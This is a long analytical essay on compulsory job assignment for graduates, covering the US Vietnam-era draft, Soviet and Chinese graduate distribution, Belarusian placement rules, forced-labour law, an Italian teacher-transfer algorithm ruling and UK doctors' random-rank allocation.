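American men who faced the draft in the 1950s and 1960s could volunteer before the Army called them. Volunteers served a year or two longer than draftees, but they could choose the Air Force or the Navy, or ask the Army for training as a mechanic or a clerk. During the Vietnam War, many men thought the extra time was worth it to stay out of the infantry.

In 1970 the President's Commission on an All-Volunteer Armed Force estimated that 76 per cent of enlisted men in 1965, just before the large build-up in Vietnam, were "true volunteers" who would have joined without a draft. In the Army the figure was 65 per cent. The rest were draftees or men who had volunteered because of the draft.

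The Army had a little over a third of the men, so these percentages imply that roughly 18 per cent of enlisted men in the other services were there because of the draft. The Air Force never drafted anyone, and the Navy and the Marines did so only occasionally, so nearly all of that 18 per cent were officially volunteers.

The Pentagon surveyed 102,000 men in uniform in late 1964, and about 38 per cent of first-term volunteers said they would not have joined without the draft. The share was higher among these newcomers than among volunteers overall, because career soldiers count as true volunteers. In the National Guard, whose members seldom went to Vietnam, a 1966 Pentagon study put the share at nearly 71 per cent, according to *Vietnam war 1954*, a history of the war.

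Such answers are not fully reliable, because a man's opinion of the Army might lead him to exaggerate or forget how reluctant he had been to join. The draft lottery provides a better test. From December 1969 the government drew birth dates at random to decide whom to call first, so men with early and late numbers were otherwise alike. *The Draft Lottery and Voluntary Enlistment in the Vietnam Era* finds that men whose numbers put them at high risk of being drafted were over-represented among volunteers, which only that risk can explain.

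The effect was weaker among men who were not white. The same study suggests that these men were already more likely to prefer enlisting to a civilian career, so the threat of the draft made less difference to them. They may have had worse civilian jobs to give up.

A high rate of volunteering is not good evidence of enthusiasm. Klassen (1966), in *Military Service in American Life Since World War II*, an analysis of the 1964 survey, warned against treating volunteering rates as a measure of patriotism. Some groups served at high rates partly because few of their members went to university or married early, both of which were ways to stay out of the military. Similarly, Belarusian graduates who arrive at their posts on time may not be enthusiastic about going.

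Men could also avoid the draft legally by qualifying for an exemption. The President's Commission complained that some had become students, trainee ministers, husbands or fathers for this reason. Some men who did not want to teach worked in schools only for as long as they needed the exemption, which gave children less experienced and less dedicated teachers.

Prison was rare. The law allowed up to five years, but Lawrence Baskir and William Strauss, who had worked on President Ford's clemency programme, counted some 210,000 men accused of draft offences in the Vietnam years, of whom only 8,750 were convicted and about 3,250 went to prison. The threat still mattered, because most men looked for a lawful way out.

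The draft also let the government pay new recruits badly. Between 1948 and 1965 it raised basic pay by about 45 per cent for enlisted men with at least two years' service and by only 4 per cent for those with less. But the Army had to replace more men, because draftees and reluctant volunteers re-enlisted much less often than true volunteers. The Commission, which President Nixon had appointed to plan the end of the draft, forecast that 26 per cent of the Army's enlisted men would have to be replaced each year if the draft continued, compared with 17 per cent in an all-volunteer Army of the same size. It had reason to make the difference look large, but men who had joined only to avoid something worse were likely to leave early.

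### Work outside the state's reach

One of Hammond's interviewees claimed, "The state cannot force scientists and engineers to go where they do not want." But he and others added that the state had more success when people had no other way to find work.

A Chinese graduate who refused a post in 1985 faced the same exclusion from state employment as one who refused in 1975, but exclusion had become less of a deterrent because there were better-paid jobs outside the state sector. Some rural collectives in prosperous regions paid more than the state, and in theory they could hire people without the consent of their previous work units. One interviewee had a friend who left a teaching job, over his unit's strong objections, for a Japanese firm in Shanghai that paid four times as much.

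This evidence comes from a few people's stories. The political climate had also relaxed since 1975, so people had less to fear from disobeying, but that alone would not explain why specialists left for places that paid better.

Evasion is harder to explain in the Soviet Union, which had almost no private employers until the late 1980s. Graduates were already failing to arrive at their assigned jobs in the early 1960s, partly because the state did not act as a single employer. A ministry in Moscow might want an engineer in Siberia while a factory director in Kiev was willing to hire the same engineer without asking for papers. Poor housing also drove people away, even when they had no better job to go to.

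In Belarus graduates can look for work in private firms or abroad, but the government has been making it harder to live without a registered job. A 2015 decree revived the Soviet idea of parasitism by imposing charges on people who could work but do not. Four ministries now exchange data every month to keep a list of the "economically inactive", and in May 2025 people on it began to receive police notices to appear before an employment commission. Since January 2025, according to the National Human Rights Index, the unemployed have needed five years of recorded work to claim a benefit of about 12 euros a month. A 22-year-old who turns down a placement cannot qualify. Unless she finds another registered job and compensates the state, the authorities may treat her as a parasite.

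The government cannot so easily stop an 18-year-old who has not yet accepted a state-funded place from leaving. Moladzbel cites the threat of placement as one reason young Belarusians choose to study abroad. They owe no service and break no rule, and many may never return. Belarus expects a shortage of workers and already encourages migrants to come from other members of the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc led by Russia. Stricter enforcement could fill a village school this year but push more young people to study abroad, leaving fewer graduates to assign in five years.

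## Why people accepted or rejected assignment

Some Soviet graduates disliked where the state sent them but still thought it had a right to send them somewhere. Fear of punishment therefore does not fully explain why graduate distribution lasted from 1933 to 1990.

### The case for going

The most familiar argument was that graduates owed the state for a free education. In *Nostalgia, Self-Determination, and Freedom of Choice* (Petrova and Sitnikova, 2025), a 51-year-old businessman in Nizhny Novgorod, Russia, said he would have gone where the state sent him because it had taught him for free and he had to repay the debt. He also asked what else he could have done, so he may have accepted the duty partly because he saw no alternative.

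For assigned work to be a fair exchange for a free degree, students should know the terms before they enrol and have some other way to study, and the length of service should bear some relation to the cost of the course. Soviet students knew they would owe three years of work, but not where or in what job. Evening study carried no work obligation but was not available in every subject, and the three-year term was the same whatever the course had cost. Graduates could also argue that they were already repaying the state through low pay, since by the mid-1980s engineers and technicians in Soviet industry earned only about a tenth more on average than manual workers.

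Others valued the certainty of a job. A 54-year-old primary school teacher recalled that students knew they would have work, so their years of study would not be wasted. This certainty probably mattered most to students whose parents had no useful contacts.

It is harder to tell how many felt a patriotic duty, because students had good reason to say they did. Chinese officials urged graduates to go where the motherland needed them most. A Soviet student who told a commission she would rather stay in Leningrad did so in front of Party and Komsomol representatives. But some of the enthusiasm was real. In the 1950s hundreds of thousands of young people, many volunteers, went to farm the "virgin lands" of Kazakhstan and Siberia, where many lived in tents at first.

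People may also put up with a bad post more readily if everyone runs the same risk of getting one. In principle, the duty to take an assigned job applied to a professor's child as much as to a peasant's. Where Soviet students chose posts in order of marks, they could see why one went to Leningrad and another to a village. The head of a theatre's costume workshop, aged 51, remembered students working hard for top marks because the best students chose first.

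### The case for refusing

The promise of equal treatment made favouritism more offensive. In a labour market, someone who loses a job to the boss's nephew was never promised fairness. The Chinese state told graduates that it placed them according to the country's needs, but they saw classmates with well-connected fathers stay in Beijing.

Officials rarely gave reasons for a particular assignment. An engineer sent to a remote town could not tell whether the planners needed him there, had made a clerical mistake or were punishing him.

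Planners sometimes used assignment to punish graduates. Many Chinese students whom the Party labelled "rightists" in 1957 went to labour camps or to the worst posts. In the Soviet Union, leading institutes turned away many Jewish graduates, whatever their marks, in the last years of Stalin's rule and again after the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. In 1965 the Ukrainian critic Ivan Dzyuba complained in *Internationalism or Russification?* that the state was sending Ukrainian graduates to other republics while Russian specialists filled posts in Ukraine. Planners could easily hide a political motive by describing any such transfer as ordinary staffing, which also made it easy for people to suspect a motive where there was none.

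Separation from family was a more ordinary objection. More than a third of Petrova and Sitnikova's oldest interviewees used the word "far", and having to leave home was usually the only drawback they named. Some rules kept couples together, but as the head of the costume workshop pointed out, the spouse who had to follow the other might have had a dream of their own.

### What Russians think of it now

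These recollections come from 90 interviews with working residents of Nizhny Novgorod between November 2023 and January 2024. Each lasted about an hour and a half and covered the person's whole working life and their views on the Soviet system and on bringing it back. Petrova and Sitnikova scored the answers 1 for negative, 2 for neutral and 3 for positive.

| Age | People interviewed | Had been assigned a job | Average score |
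|---|---|---|---|
| 51–60 | 20 | 12 | 2.5 |
| 36–50 | 25 | 2 | 2.45 |
| 22–35 | 45 | 0 | 1.95 for the Soviet system, 1.86 for bringing it back |

The middle group liked assignment almost as much as the oldest group, although only two of its members had been through it. If one person in the oldest group had given a neutral answer instead of a positive one, the two averages would have been the same. Petrova and Sitnikova found the middle group's comments even more nostalgic. Many of them had looked for their first jobs during the economic collapse of the 1990s. They had gone without the guarantee of a job and had only heard about people being sent where they did not want to go.

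The youngest group talked mostly about freedom of choice. A 27-year-old engineer thought people should do what they liked, even if that meant drinking beer and not working. But some young people saw the appeal of assignment. A 25-year-old instrument technician regretted that only about a tenth of his classmates had gone to work in the field they had studied.

The study gives a good idea of what people missed after assignment ended, but it cannot show how graduates felt in 1975 or whether their jobs suited them. Older people may like assignment because they went through it, because they grew up with Soviet ideas about duty, or because they remember their youth fondly, and the study cannot separate these explanations. Everyone in the sample had a job and lived in a large city, so it excluded teachers who stayed in the villages where the state sent them, whether they were unhappy there or came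 to love it.

None of the 90 was likely to be assigned a job if the system returned. Several wanted assignment mainly for doctors and teachers, whose services they would use. A 59-year-old pharmacist complained that all doctors wanted to work in big, prestigious hospitals and none in district ones.

People who expected the burden to fall on them may have been less keen. In April 2023 a bill in the Russian parliament proposed three years of compulsory work for students whose education the state had paid for. Research that Petrova and Sitnikova cite found the public discussion mostly hostile. Critics called the bill a return to the past and thought it unfair that fee-paying students would be exempt. People who comment on a bill online are not typical either, but their reaction is a reason not to treat fond memories of assignment as support for a new law.

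### Chinese students and the protests of 1989

Chinese students complained that job assignment gave them no choice. By the late 1980s the government was giving employers and graduates more say, but the same students now feared that only those with connections would get to choose. Some employers turned graduates away, and women had particular trouble getting hired. People joked that selling tea eggs paid better than building missiles, because even a good post paid badly compared with private trade.

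These complaints did not make job assignment a main issue in the protests of spring 1989. On 18 April, three days after the reformist leader Hu Yaobang died, students in Beijing drew up seven demands. They asked for a reassessment of Hu, a free press, the right to demonstrate, publication of leaders' incomes, more money for education and better pay for intellectuals. They did not ask for any change in how graduates got jobs.

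Anger about jobs probably contributed to some of these demands. A student who had seen an official's son get the best post had a personal reason to want leaders' finances made public. But students had complained about assignment for years without occupying Tiananmen Square, and in 1989 high inflation and Hu Yaobang's death brought many other people onto the streets.

Dingxin Zhao, a sociologist who interviewed many participants in the protests for *The Power of Tiananmen* (2001), argues that university officials had been able to keep students in line partly because they influenced which jobs students got. As more students found work for themselves, they had less to fear from these officials. If Zhao is right, assignment caused resentment but also suppressed protest, and loosening it made protest easier. The government seems to have seen a similar connection. After the army crushed the movement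 in June, the government sent many new graduates to work at the grass roots before they could take jobs in central offices.

### Whether assignment is forced labour

The International Labour Organization's Convention 29, from 1930, defines forced labour as work done under threat of a penalty and without consent. It exempts compulsory military service if the work is purely military, normal civic duties such as jury service, work by convicts under public supervision, work in emergencies such as war or famine, and minor services to a local community.

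A graduate's ordinary job in a school or factory does not seem to fit any of these. The graduate's normal wage does not matter either, because the definition does not mention pay. The argument therefore depends on whether the graduate faces a penalty and whether the graduate agreed to the work.

Moladzbel argues that the Belarusian system fails on both points. It treats the compensation that graduates must pay for refusing as the penalty, and says they have no real choice of workplace because the commission decides. It adds that a permanent system cannot count as an emergency measure. Belarus has also ratified Convention 105 of 1957, which forbids governments to use forced labour for economic development.

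Defenders reply that students accept the duty when they take a free place, and that paying back the cost of a course is not a punishment. They can point to the ILO's own 1970 recommendation on youth employment schemes. It allows compulsory service by young people who agreed to it beforehand in return for training of special value to their country's development, as long as the scheme complies with the forced-labour conventions.

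The European Court of Human Rights has decided cases very similar to this one, although Belarus has never been under its jurisdiction. In *Van der Mussele v. Belgium* (1983), a trainee lawyer objected to defending poor clients without pay. The court held that knowing about the duty when he chose his profession did not necessarily make his service voluntary. It also found that the burden was not out of proportion to the benefits of entering the profession.

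In *Chitos v. Greece* (2015), the state had paid for an army doctor's medical training and charged him over €100,000 when he left early. The court accepted that a state may require service in return for training and recover its costs from those who leave early. But it ruled against Greece, largely because the authorities had demanded payment, at high interest, while his case was still before the courts.

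This seems a better test than asking only whether the student signed. West Point cadets know before they commit roughly what they would owe if they left. In Belarus, a student who can afford fees can avoid the duty, which helps the government's case, but one who can't has much less choice. Moladzbel recommends publishing a formula for the compensation, which would make the system easier to defend.

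Petrova and Sitnikova report that Russia's education ministry rejected compulsory service for new teachers because Article 37 of the constitution lets people choose their own occupation.

### Why armies get more latitude

The exception for military service in Convention 29 covers conscripts who guard a border but not, on a strict reading, the Soviet conscripts who put up civilian buildings. Governments wanted the exception because they doubted that they could defend their countries with volunteers alone. Defence protects people whether or not they serve, so each person has a reason to let others do the fighting. A village without a doctor is a serious problem too, but a government can usually solve it by offering doctors higher pay.

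Military volunteers also agree to be sent places in a way that chemistry students do not. Taking orders is part of a soldier's job, and private firms don't compete for infantrymen. But the European court noted in the Greek case that the military exception in its convention covers conscripts, not career officers.

Even conscripts expect the state to choose fairly. During the Vietnam War, many Americans resented that students could defer the draft while other men their age were fighting. *In Pursuit of Equity: Who Serves When Not All Serve?*, a presidential commission's 1967 report, recommended choosing men by lottery, which the government began doing in 1969. Later, West Point cadets mostly accepted that the Army would choose their branch but lost trust in a procedure that made them gamble.

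### Italian teachers and the secret algorithm

In 2016 the Italian education ministry used a computer program to transfer teachers across the country. Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), a judgment of Italy's highest administrative court, concerns secondary teachers hired under a 2015 reform. They had listed the provinces where they wanted to work, but the program sent them further away even though those provinces had vacancies.

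Teachers could not find out why. Galetta and Pinotti (2023), in *Automation and Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems in the Italian Public Administration*, describe the software as a set of if-then rules whose operation was fully determined in advance. The program had not learned its rules from data, so the ministry could have explained them. In 2017, a court in Rome ordered the ministry to give a teachers' union the source code.

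The lower court that first heard the teachers' case objected to the use of an algorithm as well as to the secrecy. It thought computers should assist officials, not replace the whole administrative process. Nicotra and Varone (2019) discuss whether a procedure's size and complexity can justify handing it to an impersonal mechanism that cannot assess individual cases.

The higher court was much friendlier to automation. It said the state should generally be encouraged to automate large, standardised procedures, because a program is faster than an official and cannot be negligent or malicious. It even saw no reason in principle to exclude decisions that involve discretion. But it rejected the ministry's appeal and set two minimum conditions for using an algorithm. People must be able to know how it works, including who made it, which data it uses and what priorities it follows, and the responsible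 authority must be able to check the results and answer for them.

To meet the first condition, the ministry must both publish the code and explain the technical formula as a legal rule that people can read. The court also refused to let software companies keep their work confidential, reasoning that a firm that supplies a tool for official decisions accepts the need for openness.

The ministry had argued that the algorithm merely put its instructions into mathematical form. If so, the ministry should have been able to explain easily why a teacher who had asked for a province with vacancies was not sent there. With that explanation, teachers could have shown that the program had broken the ministry's rules, or seen that the rules were at fault.

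### British doctors and the random rank

In Britain the complaints are about the authorities' published method. New doctors must complete the first year of a training scheme, the Foundation Programme, to get full registration. The UK Foundation Programme Office (UKFPO) assigns them to one of 18 "foundation schools", regional groups of hospitals. A doctor who turns down the place owes no compensation but will struggle to start a career in the country.

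Until 2023 the office ranked applicants by their performance at medical school and their score on a situational judgement test of how they would handle problems at work. *Time for preference-informed foundation allocation?* (2022) argued that neither measure was fit for purpose. Students from ethnic minorities consistently scored lower on the test, and the ranking encouraged students to compete when the health service wanted them to work as a team. In a consultation that drew over 14,500 responses, 66 per cent favoured a random rank and 33 per cent wanted to keep the old method, according to UKFPO's *Major Change To Foundation Programme Allocation Process For 2024 Recruitment*.

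Under the new method described in UKFPO's *Allocation to a Foundation School*, applicants list the schools in order of preference, and a computer then gives each applicant a random rank. It goes through everyone in rank order and gives them their first choice if that school still has a place. Then it goes through the remaining applicants in the same order and gives each the highest school on their list that still has a place.

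This method can reward people for not putting their favourite school first. In 2026, after the office had placed those with special circumstances, London had 2.31 first choices for every place, and Severn, the area around Bristol, had 1.33, according to UKFPO's *UK Foundation Programme 2027 First preference ratios* (2026). An applicant therefore had about a 43 per cent chance of getting London if she put it first, and about a 75 per cent chance of getting Severn if she put that first. Putting Severn second was no use, because Severn and the other five schools with more first choices than places were filled by people who had put them first. If the computer went through the applicants only once, giving each her highest choice still open, as West Point's board did under the old order of merit, she could safely list her true preferences. England's rules for school admissions have banned a similar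 method, known as "first preference first", since 2007.

The results, from UKFPO's *Comparison of Foundation Programme allocation results* (2026), look good:

| Year | Method | First choice | One of top five | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Merit | 71.0% | 95.0% | 0.01% |
| 2024 | Random rank | 75.4% | 92.4% | 0.37% |
| 2025 | Random rank | 83.8% | 95.2% | 0.03% |
| 2026 | Random rank | 82.3% | 94.9% | 0.01% |

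In the last seven years of the merit system, an average of about 75 per cent of applicants got their first choice, the same as in the first year of the random rank. Ministers like to compare the 82 per cent of 2026 with the 71 per cent of 2023, which was the worst of those seven years. The big improvement came in 2025, when the algorithm had not changed. The number of people who missed their first choice fell from about 2,400 to 1,700, and London accounted for most of the fall. It had 158 more places than in 2024, and 410 fewer people put it first, even though there were over 900 more applicants.

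Some of these people may have lost interest in London. Others had probably seen the previous year's odds and chosen somewhere less competitive. Peter Prinsley, a surgeon and Labour MP, called this "strategic preferencing" in a debate in April 2026 and argued that it made the first-choice rate misleading (transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Junior Doctors’ Foundation Programme*, 2026). Students also chose tactically under the old system, but they knew their rank before they made their lists, and now they have to choose without knowing it.

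*Here, there and everywhere* (Ireland 2024) reports that a student in Manchester heard on the morning of her final exam that she had got the last of her 18 choices, Northern Ireland. She said that she would have to fly home to see her family and partner, and that the office did not consider her circumstances unique. The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, calculated that 37 times more people had got their last choice than the year before. That is correct, but the rise was from about one person to about 36, and by 2026 the number was back to about one. The 5 per cent who miss all of their top five choices, about 550 people in 2026, are a more lasting problem.

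Couples have a particular grievance, which is that when two applicants link their applications, the computer uses the worse of their two ranks. For a couple who both want London, the chance that both get in is about 19 per cent (43 per cent of 43 per cent) whether or not they link. Linking does remove the 49 per cent chance that exactly one of them gets in, which would separate them. If the computer used the better rank instead, the couple would have a 68 per cent chance of both getting in, well above the 43 per cent chance for a single applicant.

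In the consultation, people compared the random rank with a method many of them disliked, and their support did not last once they had only the new method to judge. Of 1,340 doctors surveyed from the first group placed this way, most disagreed that it was equitable, but most were glad not to have taken the old test. Graduates from ethnic minorities viewed the new method more favourably than white graduates did. Only about one in seven of the group replied, and unhappy doctors may have been more likely to do so.

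The government has changed who gets a place more than how it allocates them. A law passed in 2026 gives priority to graduates of British medical schools. All 10,810 people placed that March came from the priority group, and another 738 went onto a reserve list, according to UKFPO's *2026 Foundation Programme Allocation*. British students at foreign medical schools lost out, and some began a legal challenge on human rights grounds in July, as Times Higher Education's *British medical students abroad launch legal case over NHS places* (2026) reports.

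In April 2026 a health minister confirmed in a written answer to Parliament (Smyth, 2026, *Doctors*) that the health service was reviewing the random rank. But the office has kept it for doctors who applied in the autumn of 2026 to start in 2027.

### Lottery, merit or need

A lottery is hard to corrupt and treats everyone alike. Those who lose have no reason to think they deserved it or that an official disliked them. But they also have no way to improve their chances, and some feel their work has counted for nothing. Prinsley said, "Random is not fair," and Ekansh Rathore, a medical student from Singapore, told Ireland that there was no longer any motivation to do better than pass.

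Assignment by merit gives people some control, but only those who trust the measure are likely to accept the result. The old British ranking lost support partly because of the gap between ethnic groups. Caroline Johnson, a doctor and Conservative MP who prefers competition, acknowledged in the same debate that it can leave unpopular places with the doctors who missed the jobs they wanted. She recalled that hospitals used to limit this by combining popular and unpopular jobs in one rotation.

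Almost everyone accepts that need should count in serious cases, but someone has to decide which cases are serious. The UK Foundation Programme Office (UKFPO) places some parents, carers, disabled people and others before it runs the lottery. Under its *Criterion 1*, a parent must supply a full birth certificate, proof of address and a statement from a professional who works with the child. Pregnancy alone does not count, though it did under Soviet rules. For 2027 the office decided to place parents only near their medical school, then reversed the decision after hearing how it would affect parents.

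Such checks are intrusive, but without them people would exaggerate their needs, as Soviet graduates did with sham marriages and false medical certificates. The office also could not decide most cases by need. If half the applicants had a good reason to be in London, it would still have to choose among them.

The most acceptable arrangement may therefore be to place a few people by need and the rest by a rule that leaves officials no discretion. Prinsley wants medical schools to arrange the first year's jobs instead, because they know which students have children, partners or health problems. Chinese class advisers also knew their students well, and some used their discretion to do favours. British medical schools might behave better, but someone would need to check that they did.

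### Explanation and appeal

People judge a decision partly by whether anyone listened to them. Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested this in a 1990 experiment that set students a target for a scheduling task. Some students could comment before the experimenter fixed the target, some only afterwards, and some had no say. Those who commented beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who commented when it was too late to change anything thought it fairer than those who had no say. An authority could exploit this by holding hearings that never alter a decision, so it should also publish how many appeals succeed.

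British applicants can appeal only on the ground that the office did not follow its own procedure. An applicant with a sick parent and a low random rank therefore has no grounds for appeal if the computer worked correctly. At first the office would not reveal the ranks. In September 2026 it announced that it would send doctors their ranks once the process was over, and UKFPO plans to do the same for those starting in 2027. Doctors will then be able to see whether their own rank was low, but not how the computer placed everyone else. The office could let outsiders check that by publishing the full list of ranks and results without names.

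In *Foundation programme recruitment*, the BMA asks for a new random rank at each stage and for doctors to be able to swap places. At present a doctor with a bad rank is near the back of the queue for a region and again for a job within it. In 2023 the union proposed reversing the ranks at the second stage (BMA, *Foundation Programme Allocation Review*, 2023). That would make up for a bad rank at the first stage by giving these doctors a better choice of job, whereas a new random rank would only give them another chance at one.

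If everyone listed their preferences honestly and nobody has changed their mind, no two unlinked applicants placed by the computer can both gain by swapping regions. Suppose Priya is in Trent and wants Wales, while Owen is in Wales and wants Trent. Neither got their first choice, so the computer placed both on its second pass. When it reached the first of them, the other's place was still free, so that person could have had it. If many doctors did want to swap, that would suggest they had changed their minds or listed schools tactically.

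Moladzbel wants Belarus to create an appeals commission independent of the universities, and a right to change employer for reasons of health, family or an employer's misconduct. Such a commission needs vacancies to offer people whose appeals succeed. In 2026 the British schools had 10,810 places for the 10,810 doctors whom the office allocated, so the office could not have moved anyone until someone else withdrew or agreed to move.

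## How assignment ended, what followed, and where it has returned

China took more than ten years to stop assigning its graduates to jobs, and at one point it reversed course. The Soviet system ended within a few years, along with the planned economy it served. For a generation afterwards, Russia left graduates to find their own work, but in 2025 it passed a law that obliges medical graduates to work in the public sector.

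### China's exit, 1983 to 1994

According to Zhao's *Government Brain Drain*, people called the old Chinese procedure an "arranged marriage" because graduates and employers did not meet until the job began. Trials in 1983 let employers interview graduates first, but graduates still could not refuse.

The State Council also wanted employed scientists and technicians to move, but only in certain directions, such as from cities to the countryside and from the coast to the frontier. Hammond describes exchange centres that helped people find new employers. China had 746 of them in 1984 and about 2,000 by late 1987. They completed 16,000 transfers in 1984 and 220,000 in 1985, still a small share of the applications. From 1985 scientists could also do paid work for other units in their spare time. The authorities preferred written agreements between the two units to private deals between a scientist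 and a second employer. Some leaders accused staff who did spare-time work of neglecting their regular jobs.

The 1985 trial went much further, letting schools and employers arrange nearly two thirds of placements between themselves. Schools gained more power from this than students or work units did. But priority projects and the interior did not get enough graduates, and in 1986 the state took back control of most placements.

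Officials judged the trial by where the graduates went. Nobody seems to have checked whether the schools found them more suitable work, and one year was probably too short to tell. Whatever the schools' motives, the plan had evidently relied on sending people to places that neither they nor their teachers would have chosen.

According to Zhao, the retreat ended in 1987, when China introduced two-way selection nationwide. Schools recommended students, and employers met and negotiated with them directly. The government reasoned that employers and graduates knew more than it did about which skills suited which jobs.

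Graduates could now look for a job on their own at little risk. Suppose a student in Wuhan hopes to work for a trading company in Guangzhou. If the company turns her down, the state still has to find her a post. Under the old rules, a graduate who refused an assignment had to repay the cost of tuition and could not work in the public sector for some years.

Two-way selection probably also changed which graduates were left for the planners to assign. Popular employers could take the students they liked best, so those left would increasingly have been the ones nobody had picked. The interior may have received weaker graduates as well as fewer.

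The guarantee became harder to keep as the universities grew. State employers had filled many of their vacancies, while private firms were beginning to offer competitive pay. In 1993 the State Council announced that most graduates would choose their own careers in future. In 1994 the State Education Commission specified that the government would give graduates information and guidance but would no longer guarantee them a job.

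The change was gradual. The Commission called the new arrangement a pilot. Its ruling that April affected only the minority who paid for their own studies, and officials kept assigning other graduates to jobs for some time. In Shen and Xu's survey, the biggest shift to market jobs came among people who started work after 1997.

Wang (2021), in *Growing Out of the Plan*, considers the reforms of 1978 to 1994 a success and credits their gradual, "dual-track" approach. The idea comes from Barry Naughton's work on the wider Chinese economy. In the 1980s a factory had to deliver a fixed quota to the state at a low price, but it could sell the rest of its output on the market. As the market grew, the plan mattered less, and nobody had to abolish it all at once. Wang argues that graduate placement followed the same path, from a Soviet-type system to a rudimentary market. Naughton also stressed that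 the reforms developed in unexpected ways, which fits the false start of 1985.

Wang's argument is convincing if success means reaching a market without suddenly leaving a whole cohort of graduates to fend for themselves. But while a steel mill could go on delivering its quota as it produced more for the market, a graduate who took a job in Guangzhou was one fewer for Gansu. Having two tracks also let the children of well-connected families try the market first and then use contacts to get one of the better assigned posts. The reforms count as a success only if one abandons the aim of staffing the interior, which the government had refused to abandon in 1986.

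### The end of Soviet distribution

The Soviet system began to weaken before it was abolished. In 1987 the leadership told universities to train more students under contracts with enterprises, which would pay part of the cost, much as Fominykh had proposed. Enterprises that had to cover their own costs became less willing to take graduates they did not need. From 1988 co-operatives, which were in effect private businesses, could also hire and often paid more. By 1990 graduate distribution had largely stopped working. In April 1991 the Russian republic passed an employment law that recognised unemployment and left people free not to work, and the Soviet Union broke up that December.

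Chinese graduates had other ways to find work before they lost the guarantee of a job, while Russian graduates lost theirs as the economy collapsed. In the 1990s many Russian vocational schools went on training people for jobs that had disappeared or for factories that were about to close.

### Pay and careers after the Chinese reform

Zhao uses the 1994 reform to estimate what happened to graduates once they had to compete for work. The data come from a 2005 survey of about 1 per cent of China's population. Zhao infers from birth dates whether people graduated before or after the reform, and compares the pay of the two groups. Since older workers generally earn more, Zhao subtracts the pay difference between less educated people of the same ages, and the remainder may be the effect of the reform.

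Among people born between 1971 and 1975, those who graduated after the reform earned about 4 per cent less than expected. A second method, which uses data only on graduates and tests for a sudden drop in earnings at the cut-off date, gives about 5 per cent. The drop was larger in places with more primary schools per head. Zhao takes this as a sign that people who would once have had a guaranteed teaching job were now competing for other work.

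The later graduates were also 1.1 percentage points more likely to work for themselves or own a business, and 2.1 points less likely to work in the public sector. The second change is small for graduates. Zhao considers it large because only 17.2 per cent of the sample worked in the public sector, but the sample includes people who never went beyond middle school. Few of them had state jobs, and graduates were 66 to 78 points more likely to have one. The drop was entirely in state enterprises, while government offices and public institutions employed about the same share of graduates as before.

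The effect on private business seems to have been larger. After 1994, more private manufacturing firms opened in places with many students of related subjects, such as metallurgy and textile engineering, and more private medical firms in places with many medical students. Zhao found no similar pattern for state manufacturers or for restaurants, which need few graduates. Places with many science students also rose in the national rankings for trademarks and design patents, but not for invention patents, which must meet the highest standard.

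Many graduates before 1994 had found their own jobs and some after it still received an assigned post, so Zhao's estimate, which treats that year as a clean break, may understate the effect on pay. But graduates' pay usually rises faster with age than other people's. Even without a reform, the pay gap between 30-year-olds and 33-year-olds in 2005 would probably have been wider among graduates than among less educated workers. Zhao's estimate grows to 7 per cent when the sample covers people born from 1969 to 1979, as it would if age explained part of it, though the reform may also have hit later graduates harder. The study leaves out Beijing and Shanghai, where many graduates most wanted to work.

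Other reforms could also explain these results. In 1994 China also changed its tax system and devalued its currency. Zhao found that graduates' pay did not fall significantly more in places with more foreign trade or higher tax revenue, which is some evidence that these two reforms did not cause the fall in pay. That test does not rule out the privatisation of state enterprises, which would also have pushed graduates out of state jobs and made it easier to start a firm. In a broader group of industries that employ graduates, the number of new private firms had already jumped in 1993.

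Even if the 4 per cent estimate is right, graduates did not necessarily end up in worse jobs. The figure combines any gain from better matching with the loss from having to compete. It also leaves out the value of being able to refuse a post in Gansu.

Many Chinese students still want the kind of job the state used to assign. In *Brain Drain to the State Sector*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2024) report that 64 per cent of the students they surveyed strongly preferred to work for the state. Good test results and attending an elite university improved the chances of an offer, but so did being male, belonging to the Party, and having rich or high-status parents.

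### Finding a first job in Russia

Bühler and Konietzka (2008), in *The Transition from School to Work in Russia During and After Socialism*, used a 2005 survey of 6,455 Russians aged 18 to 55. They looked at when people left education, when they started work and what they did in between. The table shows what people did immediately after leaving school, college or university:

| Situation | Left in 1985–90 | Left in 1991–99 | Left in 2000–05 |
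|---|---|---|---|
| Women: working | 81.7% | 61.3% | 57.8% |
| Women: unemployed | 2.7% | 10.6% | 14.6% |
| Women: at home | 10.8% | 21.1% | 20.2% |
| Men: working | 51.0% | 48.1% | 59.4% |
| Men: unemployed | 7.6% | 14.6% | 14.2% |
| Men: military service | 30.3% | 24.3% | 12.1% |

Half of women found work within two months in the late 1980s and within three months in the 1990s. But the slowest quarter, who took at least three months before 1991, took at least 20 months afterwards. Women also started in lower-level jobs. The share who began in simple white-collar work rose from 20 per cent in the late 1980s to 34 per cent in 2000–05, and the share who began as professionals fell slightly, although the share leaving education with a university degree had doubled.

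Unemployment among men also doubled, but fewer of them went into the army, so the share who went straight to work changed little in the 1990s. Allowing for military service, men who left education in 1985–90 started work no faster than those who left in the 1990s. Men's prospects had begun to worsen in the early 1980s, when the state was still assigning graduates.

These figures reflect an economic collapse as well as the end of assignment, and they include people the state had never assigned to jobs, such as those who left education after general secondary school. If the end of assignment was the main reason first jobs became harder to find, university and technical-college graduates should have lost much of their lead over these school leavers.

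The next table, calculated from Bühler and Konietzka's regression results, shows how fast graduates started work compared with the school leavers. A figure of 2 means that in any month, graduates who had not yet started work were about twice as likely to start as school leavers who had not.

| Group | Left education in 1966–90 | Left education in 1991–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Women from universities | 1.6 | 1.6 |
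| Women from technical colleges | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Men from universities | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Men from technical colleges | 1.0 | 2.2 |

Only the women from technical colleges lost ground. The other groups kept their lead or increased it, so the slump probably did more harm than the loss of assigned jobs. The comparison is not conclusive, because employers can be choosier in a slump and tend to prefer the better educated, which might hide some of the harm from ending assignment. A slump also cannot explain why women's prospects kept getting worse after 1999, when the economy was growing again.

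Bühler and Konietzka stress that the changes were gradual. Particular kinds of education still led to particular kinds of first job. Many firms and schools worked much as before, even though nobody was telling firms whom to hire or schools where to send their students.

Neither study measures whether people's work suited them, or what happened to schools and clinics in remote places. There seems to be no good before-and-after comparison of either, although staffing those schools and clinics was the strongest reason for assignment.

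### Russia's new work duty

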